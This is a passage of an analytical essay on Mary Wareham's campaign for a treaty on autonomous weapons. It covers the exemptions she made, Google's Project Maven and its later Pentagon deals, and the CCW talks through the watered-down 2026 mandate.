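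In the same answer she exempted Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets fired at Israel, and Phalanx, an American system that defends ships. These systems allow less time to deliberate than the Harpy does, since a crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. The operational components explain the exemption better, because a missile defence protects a particular ship or place, engages briefly and aims at objects. The Harpy also aims at objects, so it differs from Phalanx mainly in how widely and how long it searches.

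This doesn't explain her objection to the Samsung sentry gun on the Korean border. The gun stays in one place, and Wareham herself said in 2014 that an operator looked and decided whether to fire. By that account, it leaves more to a person than Phalanx does. Unlike Phalanx, though, it shoots people. In its May paper, the campaign suggested banning systems that select and attack humans "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control", because such systems represent a person by data such as weight, heat or sound. That ban would cover the gun if it has the automatic mode that many reports describe. The type of target is one of the operational components, but a ban that applies however much control the operator has must rest instead on the argument from dignity.

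Wareham's line is easier to defend as two separate rules, one limiting how far a weapon may search and the other forbidding it to select people. The landmine ban, which she knew well, is a precedent for the second. She told Rodsted that an armed group that uses an infrared sensor to set off an explosive device has in effect made an antipersonnel landmine, and that the ban had already dealt with "the dumb end" of the problem.

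Her description of the targets as future weapons does not fit well with this line. She told Rodsted that the preemptive ban was about future systems and "not these existing ones", but she told Collective 20 that Israel was already selling the Harpy to Azerbaijan and other countries. She also said "it helps to look at them", so she may have meant that the campaign studied existing weapons as signs of what was coming, although "going after" is a strong phrase for studying them.

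Another of Wareham's answers to Collective 20 contains a better solution. She said the burden of proof lay with the states developing the weapons, which would have to explain how human control worked and argue for an exemption, as states had done in past treaty negotiations. That test makes a weapon's age irrelevant and would have required the owners of Iron Dome and Phalanx to make their case, whereas Wareham exempted both systems in advance.

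Manufacturers could exploit an exemption for defensive weapons. Wareham told Rodsted that the French defence industry was promising not to build a fully autonomous weapon but offering to build the system that would defend against one. She was glad that nobody admitted to developing the weapons, but thought everyone was "playing with words" until a treaty settled the matter.

### Runaway machines, arms races and policing

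Roboticists had warned Wareham early in the campaign that if one side's autonomous weapon met the other's, each would react to the other and the exchange could escalate in a way that nobody could "dial back". She compared this to algorithms causing stock market crashes.

The comparison is her only evidence, but the argument has an advantage over most of the campaign's others because it does not assume that the machines perform badly. An army can test its own weapon thoroughly and still not know how it will behave against unfamiliar enemy software. Predictability, one of the technological components, therefore depends partly on the opponent. The argument also gives military powers a self-interested reason to accept limits, which Scharre thought the campaign's humanitarian case did not.

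Rodsted asked how autonomous weapons fitted with the laws of war. Wareham said that those laws "were written for humans, not for machines", and that she doubted anyone still believed a programmer could build the laws into a weapon. Even if it could be done, she said, there would be "the stupid autonomous weapon systems before you have these super smart ones". This is a good answer to people who expect better machines to solve the problem, since armies might not wait for them. But it is an argument for a restriction only until the smarter weapons exist.

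She accepted that the weapons had attractions, including fewer soldiers dying, but said there is never "a clean battlefield" because civilians are always caught up in the fighting. She agreed with Rodsted that an arms race was a strong possibility, and complained about how people in Washington used the idea. Think tanks and defence contractors told her that the United States acted responsibly and China did not, and that if China invested, America had to as well. She called this a "self perpetuating circle" in which Russia was also caught. Developing countries, she said, refused to accept the arms race as inevitable and looked at how it would destabilise their regions.

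She is right that such claims can help to bring about the race they describe, but they can also be true. Her own August report described China as among the countries most advanced in pursuing the weapons, so an American official had reason to worry about Chinese investment. The way out of such a race is an agreement that binds the competitors, so their absence from a treaty is a serious problem for her strategy.

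Wareham also wanted the rules to cover policing, crowd control and borders. The campaign chose the phrase "use of force" partly so that a treaty would apply to law enforcement as well as war. She gave the example of Palantir, a software company working with US immigration authorities along the Mexican border. The example illustrates her concern about "digital dehumanization", in which systems sort people into categories that someone could later use to choose whom to kill. It is weak evidence about weapons, because such surveillance equipment does not select anyone for attack.

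### Her letter to Google, and what became of its pledge

That concern had led her to write to Google's Sergey Brin and Sundar Pichai on 13 March 2018 about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to process more drone footage than analysts could watch. Google was supplying software to help recognise objects. In the letter, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) put online, Wareham warned that identifying objects "could quickly blur into AI-driven identification of 'targets'". She asked Google to explain its involvement and safeguards, to support a treaty publicly, and to commit to not working on fully autonomous weapons. She also reminded them that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had told a British parliamentary committee in 2016 that it supported a ban by treaty.

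In a statement quoted on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' website, Google replied that the work was "for non-offensive purposes" and that the software flagged images for people to review. If so, Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and Wareham had said only that it could contribute to one. Her worry is about what information the operator gets. When software has already sorted the footage, the person who decides on a strike may see only what it picked out.

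Google's employees protested, several resigned, and the company did not renew the contract. It then published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Wareham told Rodsted that the campaign was holding Google to that pledge, though she acknowledged that other companies had taken over the Maven work.

Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google's revised *AI Principles* refers to "appropriate human oversight" and to widely accepted principles of international law. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists Google as one of eight companies with agreements for such networks.

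The Next Web quoted a clause in the contract that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without appropriate human oversight and control. But in Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, experts said the clause imposed no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, added that Google would have to remove technical safeguards if they prevented a lawful use the government wanted. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, but the company went ahead.

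In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of "resourcing". The dispute inside the company continued into October, when the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

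The campaign had no way to make Google keep its promise. That undercuts the confidence Wareham showed in 2020, but it supports her argument for binding law.

### When to leave Geneva

Wareham told Rodsted that a treaty was inevitable, and that the open questions were where states would negotiate it, how strong it would be and who would join. The CCW was due to hold a review conference in December 2021. She regarded these conferences, normally held every five years, as the moment when states are supposed to adopt new protocols, and she cited the CCW's ban on blinding lasers as evidence that they could. If states failed again, she said, "oftentimes that's the moment to leave".

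CCW states had planned four weeks of talks for 2020 and 2021 but lost much of that time. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), a disagreement about whether a partly online meeting had official status contributed to the last-minute postponement of the CCW's annual meeting in November 2020. States did not agree on a programme of work until April 2021, and the review conference then ended without a negotiating mandate.

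Wareham had already considered two alternatives to the CCW. One was a UN General Assembly resolution, the route that had led to the Arms Trade Treaty and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. She disliked the limited access for campaigners and the convoluted way such talks are concluded, which lets some states "create real trouble with the text and then not actually sign". The other was a stand-alone process among willing governments, as with landmines and cluster munitions. She told Collective 20 that states could negotiate anywhere, and that earlier talks had taken her to a football stadium in Dublin and a conference hall in Oslo. Leaving the CCW had another advantage, which she did not mention. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so a protocol to it would probably not have covered policing and border control.

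A stand-alone process might take a long time to start, but she wanted states to adopt the text within 18 months "at the most". She thought that otherwise the committed officials would move on, the rest would forget the original purpose, and the text would suffer. Her experience supports the limit. Governments adopted the landmine treaty within a year of Canada's call for one in October 1996, and the cluster munitions treaty 15 months after the process for it began in Oslo in February 2007.

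Wareham told Rodsted that the effort to get a treaty still lacked a core group of countries "really committed to this", and that those countries would have to choose the forum. The campaign was concentrating on a "movable middle" that included Canada, Norway, Germany, France and Britain. These countries were moving slowly. According to her August report, Canada's prime minister had instructed his foreign minister in December 2019 to advance efforts towards a ban, but Canadian officials had not supported calls for a new treaty.

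### A treaty without the major powers

Wareham thought that the commitment of the countries that joined a treaty and the clarity of its text mattered more than the number of signatures. She admitted that this was "still challenging" to say about a treaty without the United States, Russia and China, which the campaign very much wanted in it. But she did not think those countries could keep everyone else in the CCW forever. She told Collective 20 that the United States had put the talks there "because they thought they could control it".

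She had often heard that such a treaty would be unverifiable and that no big country would sign. She replied that people can always find reasons not to act, and that she would rather work with those who were acting. That is sensible advice to a coalition, but it does not answer the objections.

Wareham gave a better answer when she pointed out that landmine casualties had fallen remarkably since the 1997 treaty, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. She also described signs that stigma was already affecting the arms industry, even without a treaty on killer robots. Defence manufacturers had taken down web pages that presented full autonomy as a goal, and one large contractor had made a slick film with the theme "the human is everywhere". This is evidence that companies changed how they talk, and the change may also have made it harder for outsiders to find out what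 they were building.

Armies and armed groups in many countries laid landmines, so a treaty could save lives by changing what those countries did, even if the great powers stayed out. But Wareham told Rodsted that only a few states, chiefly the United States, China, Russia, Israel and South Korea, were investing heavily in autonomous weapons, and that developing countries expected to be the victims. If only those developing countries joined a treaty, it would not bind the states investing in the weapons.

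Her three components also make violations hard to detect. An inspector might establish what a weapon can aim at, but could not easily tell afterwards whether its operator had understood it or had taken time to think. A ban on systems that target people would be somewhat easier to check, because investigators could look for sensors and software designed to detect people. If Germany, France and Britain joined, the treaty would also restrain some countries with large arms industries. But it would offer little protection to people who fear American, Russian or Chinese weapons unless stigma also influenced those governments.

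## Her statements to the UN talks, 2014–2024, and what the talks produced

In Geneva, Wareham addressed the diplomats who would have to agree to a treaty, including those whose governments were blocking one. She was enthusiastic about the CCW at first, but by 2023 she was telling its delegates that it was time to leave. She spoke for the campaign until she stepped down as its coordinator, and afterwards only for Human Rights Watch, so her last two statements give no figure for the coalition.

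| Date | Coalition | Demand | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 51 organisations in 24 countries | Preemptive ban on development, production and use | "Excited"; warm thanks to the chair |
| April 2018 | More than 60 organisations | Ban treaty "without delay" | Businesslike |
| August 2018 | 76 organisations in 32 countries | Mandate to negotiate a ban treaty | Thanks the chair; requests for more time "sound like excuses" |
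| March 2019 | Not stated | Treaty to ban killer robots | Thanks the chair; suspects the military powers' motives |
| November 2019 | More than 130 organisations in 60 countries | Ban treaty that also preserves human control, "here at the CCW or elsewhere" | Accuses Russia and the United States by name |
| March 2023 | Not stated | Two prohibitions, plus duties covering other weapons | Calls the CCW a "convenient talk shop" |
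| November 2024 | Not stated | Treaty to "prohibit and regulate" | Milder; progress is "falling short" |

### How her patience ran out

In her opening *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement* on 13 May 2014 (Wareham, 2014), she called the CCW the logical place to consider whether the world needed new law. She expected the week to lead to an agreement that November to set up a formal expert group "with a view to negotiations". She noted that more than 40 countries had spoken about killer robots over the previous year, but only the United States and Britain had publicly explained their policies.

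Three days later, in a closing *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement* (Wareham, 2014), she asked for "perhaps four weeks instead of four days" of talks. She had heard several countries call for a ban and none "vigorously defend" the weapons, and took this as a sign of interest in continuing and perhaps in a binding instrument. That was too hopeful. A government can keep its options open without defending a weapon that supposedly doesn't exist yet, by saying that the time is not ripe, as the American delegation did that week. In April 2016 the campaign was still pressing for the expert group, and in 2024 the CCW gave the subject two weeks, half of what she had asked for in 2014.

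Her closing statement also cited the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war on taking account of the principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience". The clause makes public feeling a legal argument, which may be one reason she so often told diplomats about opinion polls and open letters. In March 2019 she mentioned that more than 4,500 AI experts had called for a treaty, among them Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who had won computing's Turing Award that week. In November 2019 she cited a new poll in which three-quarters of respondents in ten European countries wanted their governments to work towards a ban. But a poll of Europeans was unlikely to sway Russia or the United States, whose objections were an obstacle to a treaty.

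In her April 2018 *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (Wareham, 2018), she told the new expert group that states should commit to negotiating a ban treaty, specify the human control they required over the critical functions and over each individual attack, and pass national laws against the weapons. A country could have passed such a law without agreement in Geneva, but the law would have bound only that country.

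By August she was losing patience. In her *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* she dismissed codes of conduct, "meek political declarations" and more committees, and said that only a ban treaty would do. She said that the African Group, the Non-Aligned Movement, Brazil, Austria, Chile, Colombia and Panama wanted to negotiate a treaty to retain human control "or prohibit" the weapons. The "or" covered both governments that wanted a ban and governments that wanted a rule on human control, some of which had not asked for a ban.

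She was blunter in March 2019, telling the delegates "I will be frank" in another *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. She described a growing concern that the military powers were using the talks to placate campaigners, distract the public and manage the press. As evidence, she cited the heavy investment by states opposing a treaty in weapons with less and less human control. This investment gives those states a motive to avoid a treaty, but it doesn't show that they were attending in bad faith, since they may have believed that existing law was enough. Wareham said the campaign's faith in the forum was "rapidly dissipating" and that it would do more of its work in national capitals and at the General Assembly.

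That November, in another *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, she accused "a couple of states" of abusing consensus to hold back the majority, just after naming Russia and the United States. She called the new commitments to discuss "normative frameworks" and more guiding principles "diplomatic treading water", and asked whether the purpose of the talks was to legitimise killer robots. She also asked states what they planned to do outside the CCW in the coming year, and welcomed a symposium Brazil was organising for February.

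### A growing coalition and a static list

The coalition had 61 member organisations in April 2016 and barely more in April 2018, but it more than doubled in size over the next 19 months. Wareham counted 172 organisations in 62 countries when she left in March 2021, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) claimed over 270 in more than 70 countries in a statement to a UN meeting in New York. The number of organisations is a better measure of growth than the number of countries. On 13 May 2014 Wareham said the coalition's 51 organisations were in 24 countries, and on 16 May she said it was "active in more than 70". The first figure presumably counted where members were based, and the second where they worked.

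Governments came to support a ban much more slowly than organisations joined the coalition. Between July 2018 and August 2020, when the coalition was growing fastest, the campaign's list of states backing a ban grew from 26 to 30. New member organisations could lobby in more capitals, but most of the governments not on the list had been hearing the argument for years.

### From a ban to prohibition and regulation

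Until the end of 2019 Wareham asked the CCW for a ban, though in March 2019 she observed that many of the 90 states attending wanted a treaty to "prohibit or restrict" the weapons. That November she wanted the ban treaty to preserve human control as well. The campaign's policy papers changed before her statements did. Its proposal of May 2020 combined prohibitions with conditions on weapons that would remain legal.

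The public language took longer to change. Wareham's farewell essay of March 2021 looked forward to a treaty "banning killer robots". In December 2021 her colleague Steve Goose told Euronews that the weapons deserved "a pre-emptive ban" because they were still under development. By March 2023, in her *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting*, Wareham was asking for a treaty with three parts:

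- a prohibition on autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control;
- a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people;
- positive obligations to keep meaningful human control over other weapons with elements of autonomy.

In November 2024, in her *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting Discussion*, she described the call to "prohibit and regulate" as "longstanding". It was by then more than four years old, but in August 2018 she had told the same forum that only a ban would be enough. The campaign also obscured this change in its New York statement of May 2025. By leaving out the word "ban", it could truthfully say that since 2013 it had "consistently called" for a binding instrument that rejects automated killing and ensures human control.

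The new demand was partly a retreat, but the definition of the weapon had also changed. In 2014 Wareham wanted to ban weapons that select and engage targets *without meaningful human control*. In 2023 she described autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on sensor data instead of human inputs. This covers many more systems, probably including the missile defences she had exempted in 2020. Nobody in the campaign wanted to ban all of those, so a treaty on this wider class needed rules for the weapons it would leave legal. The treaty would go further than the old ban in one respect, because it would forbid any autonomous weapon that targets people, however closely someone supervised it.

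Part of the campaign's own treaty is now open to the objection Bonnie Docherty made to regulation in 2018. An army that may legally own a weapon for short flights over a small area could also use it for long flights over a large one, or sell it to someone who ignores the limits.

One likely reason for the change is that governments were already using the phrase "prohibitions and regulations". The Non-Aligned Movement had called for both, and so did the Belén Communiqué of February 2023. Nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean endorsed the communiqué, and Wareham quoted it with approval. A treaty combining prohibitions and regulations had far more supporters than a ban.

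The word "preemptive" was also going out of date. The campaign's representative said in New York in 2025 that people saw autonomous weapons as a future problem when the campaign began, but that there were now reports of weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy" in Gaza and Ukraine. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that armies had in some instances used drones able to strike independently, but not yet widely. Even this limited use means that states can no longer ban the whole class of weapons before anyone uses them.

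### Her own verdict in 2021

In *Passing the Baton*, Wareham gave the campaign much of the credit for a "widespread acknowledgement" that killer robots are "a serious existential threat to humanity" and, like climate change, need immediate multilateral action. As evidence, she wrote that nearly 100 countries had recognised that human control matters when force is used, and that many wanted a negotiated treaty to "ban or restrict" the weapons.

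The evidence supports a smaller claim, because a government can agree that human control matters without thinking that humanity's existence is at stake. She also left out how few of these countries had called for a ban, although she had counted them herself seven months earlier. The campaign's real achievement by 2021 was making human control the standard by which governments discussed these weapons, and keeping those discussions going through nine meetings.

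Wareham wrote hopefully that, although the pandemic had interrupted the diplomacy, officials in key states were saying that "the wheels are turning" to prepare for negotiations. Nine months later, the CCW's review conference closed without a mandate to negotiate. By then Wareham had moved back to New Zealand, where she kept working for Human Rights Watch. She continued to make statements in Geneva and give interviews, including the 2024 Australian interview.

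### Looking for another forum

In March 2023 she told delegates that the CCW had repeatedly shown itself "incapable of producing a credible outcome". She said she could not understand why some still thought it an appropriate forum, "let alone 'the' appropriate forum". Like-minded countries, deciding by vote, had negotiated strong treaties elsewhere in 15 months or less. A new forum could also include countries that had never joined the CCW.

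She was just as critical of two voluntary initiatives from the month before, an American political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and a Dutch "call to action". Both accepted that states would keep developing and acquiring autonomous weapons as long as they complied with existing law, and she feared this would encourage investment. She said such texts appeal to countries that oppose new law but want to look as though they are "doing something". She worried that governments would offer a weak voluntary standard in place of a treaty. The counterargument is that a voluntary standard may be the most that Washington would accept, and that a weak standard is better than none.

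By November 2024 she no longer told states to leave the CCW, saying only that their discussions "do not need to be limited to the confines" of it. The UN General Assembly now offered an alternative. One of its committees had just adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons with what she called an "overwhelmingly high number of votes", and informal consultations would follow in New York in 2025. She said she "can't wait to participate", although in 2020 she had been wary of the General Assembly because it gave campaigners little access. She now also complained about access in Geneva, where the 2024 informal consultations had separated the CCW's member states from observer delegations.

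No single country can veto a resolution in the General Assembly, so the votes there showed world opinion more clearly than the talks in Geneva did. But a resolution that calls for consultations does not commit anyone to a treaty, and a state risks little by voting for it.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's expert group finished its work in September 2026, shortly before the next review conference. On the last scheduled day, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that US and Russian resistance had put any agreement in doubt. The group agreed on a text the next day. According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), nearly 130 countries accepted a definition of the weapons as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns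 for such a treaty, called the text "heavily watered-down".

The review conference opened on Monday 16 November with a message from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that he urged states to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Wareham's own New Zealand, had proposed opening negotiations. Russia promptly blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), and the conference had to cancel some formal meetings.

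Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that it had counted 98 governments in favour of one. The United States, Russia and Israel were against. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened next to the draft.

1. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states supported a deadline of one year.
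2. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". The new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary".
3. On Friday afternoon the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
4. During the night this turned into a protocol again, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
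5. At about two in the morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The loss of "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than the change of verb, which got most of the attention. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry release that describes the result as a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument", so "elaborate" may mean much the same as "negotiate". But a protocol is the form in which the CCW makes binding rules, whereas an instrument could be a declaration. And without "prohibitions and restrictions", the drafters don't have to forbid or limit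 anything. Russia objected to those words, although they appear almost unchanged in the convention's full title.

Løvold is a partisan, and he relied on delegates for parts of his account of the closed meetings. But the news agencies confirmed its main points. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

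The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) attributes Russian and American resistance to a reluctance among countries that have the technology "to have their hands tied", though this is a reporter's account of their motives. The Russian head of delegation reportedly gave a procedural reason, that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. The American declaration of 2023 suggests a more principled position, that existing law already governs these weapons and states need only apply it responsibly. The wording about codifying existing law would have suited that position well.

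### An achievement or a watered-down mandate?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Thöni also called it a "significant achievement" and said the deal showed that diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results" in a divided world. In a statement quoted by The New Indian Express, the campaign called it a "watered-down mandate" that set no clear course towards binding law. Verity Coyle, deputy director for arms at Human Rights Watch, found it "disappointing". A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, The News International, 2026).

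Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, had reason to be relieved. In March 2023, by Wareham's account, she had complained of "stagnation" in these talks, and on the Monday of the conference it was unclear whether states would even agree on an agenda. They left with a task, a date and the participation of Russia and the United States, which would probably not take part in a treaty negotiated elsewhere. Thöni expected the next two years to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation. Wareham had been asking for a structure close to this, though the text no longer contained the words for it.

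The campaign's description is still the more accurate one. Wareham asked in 2018 for a mandate to negotiate a ban treaty, and eight years later states had not agreed to negotiate any binding treaty. The mandate also keeps the consensus rule, both for settling the instrument's contents and for deciding whether it will be binding. Russia or the United States could block it at either stage, and both will have seen in November how much the majority was prepared to give up to keep them in the talks.
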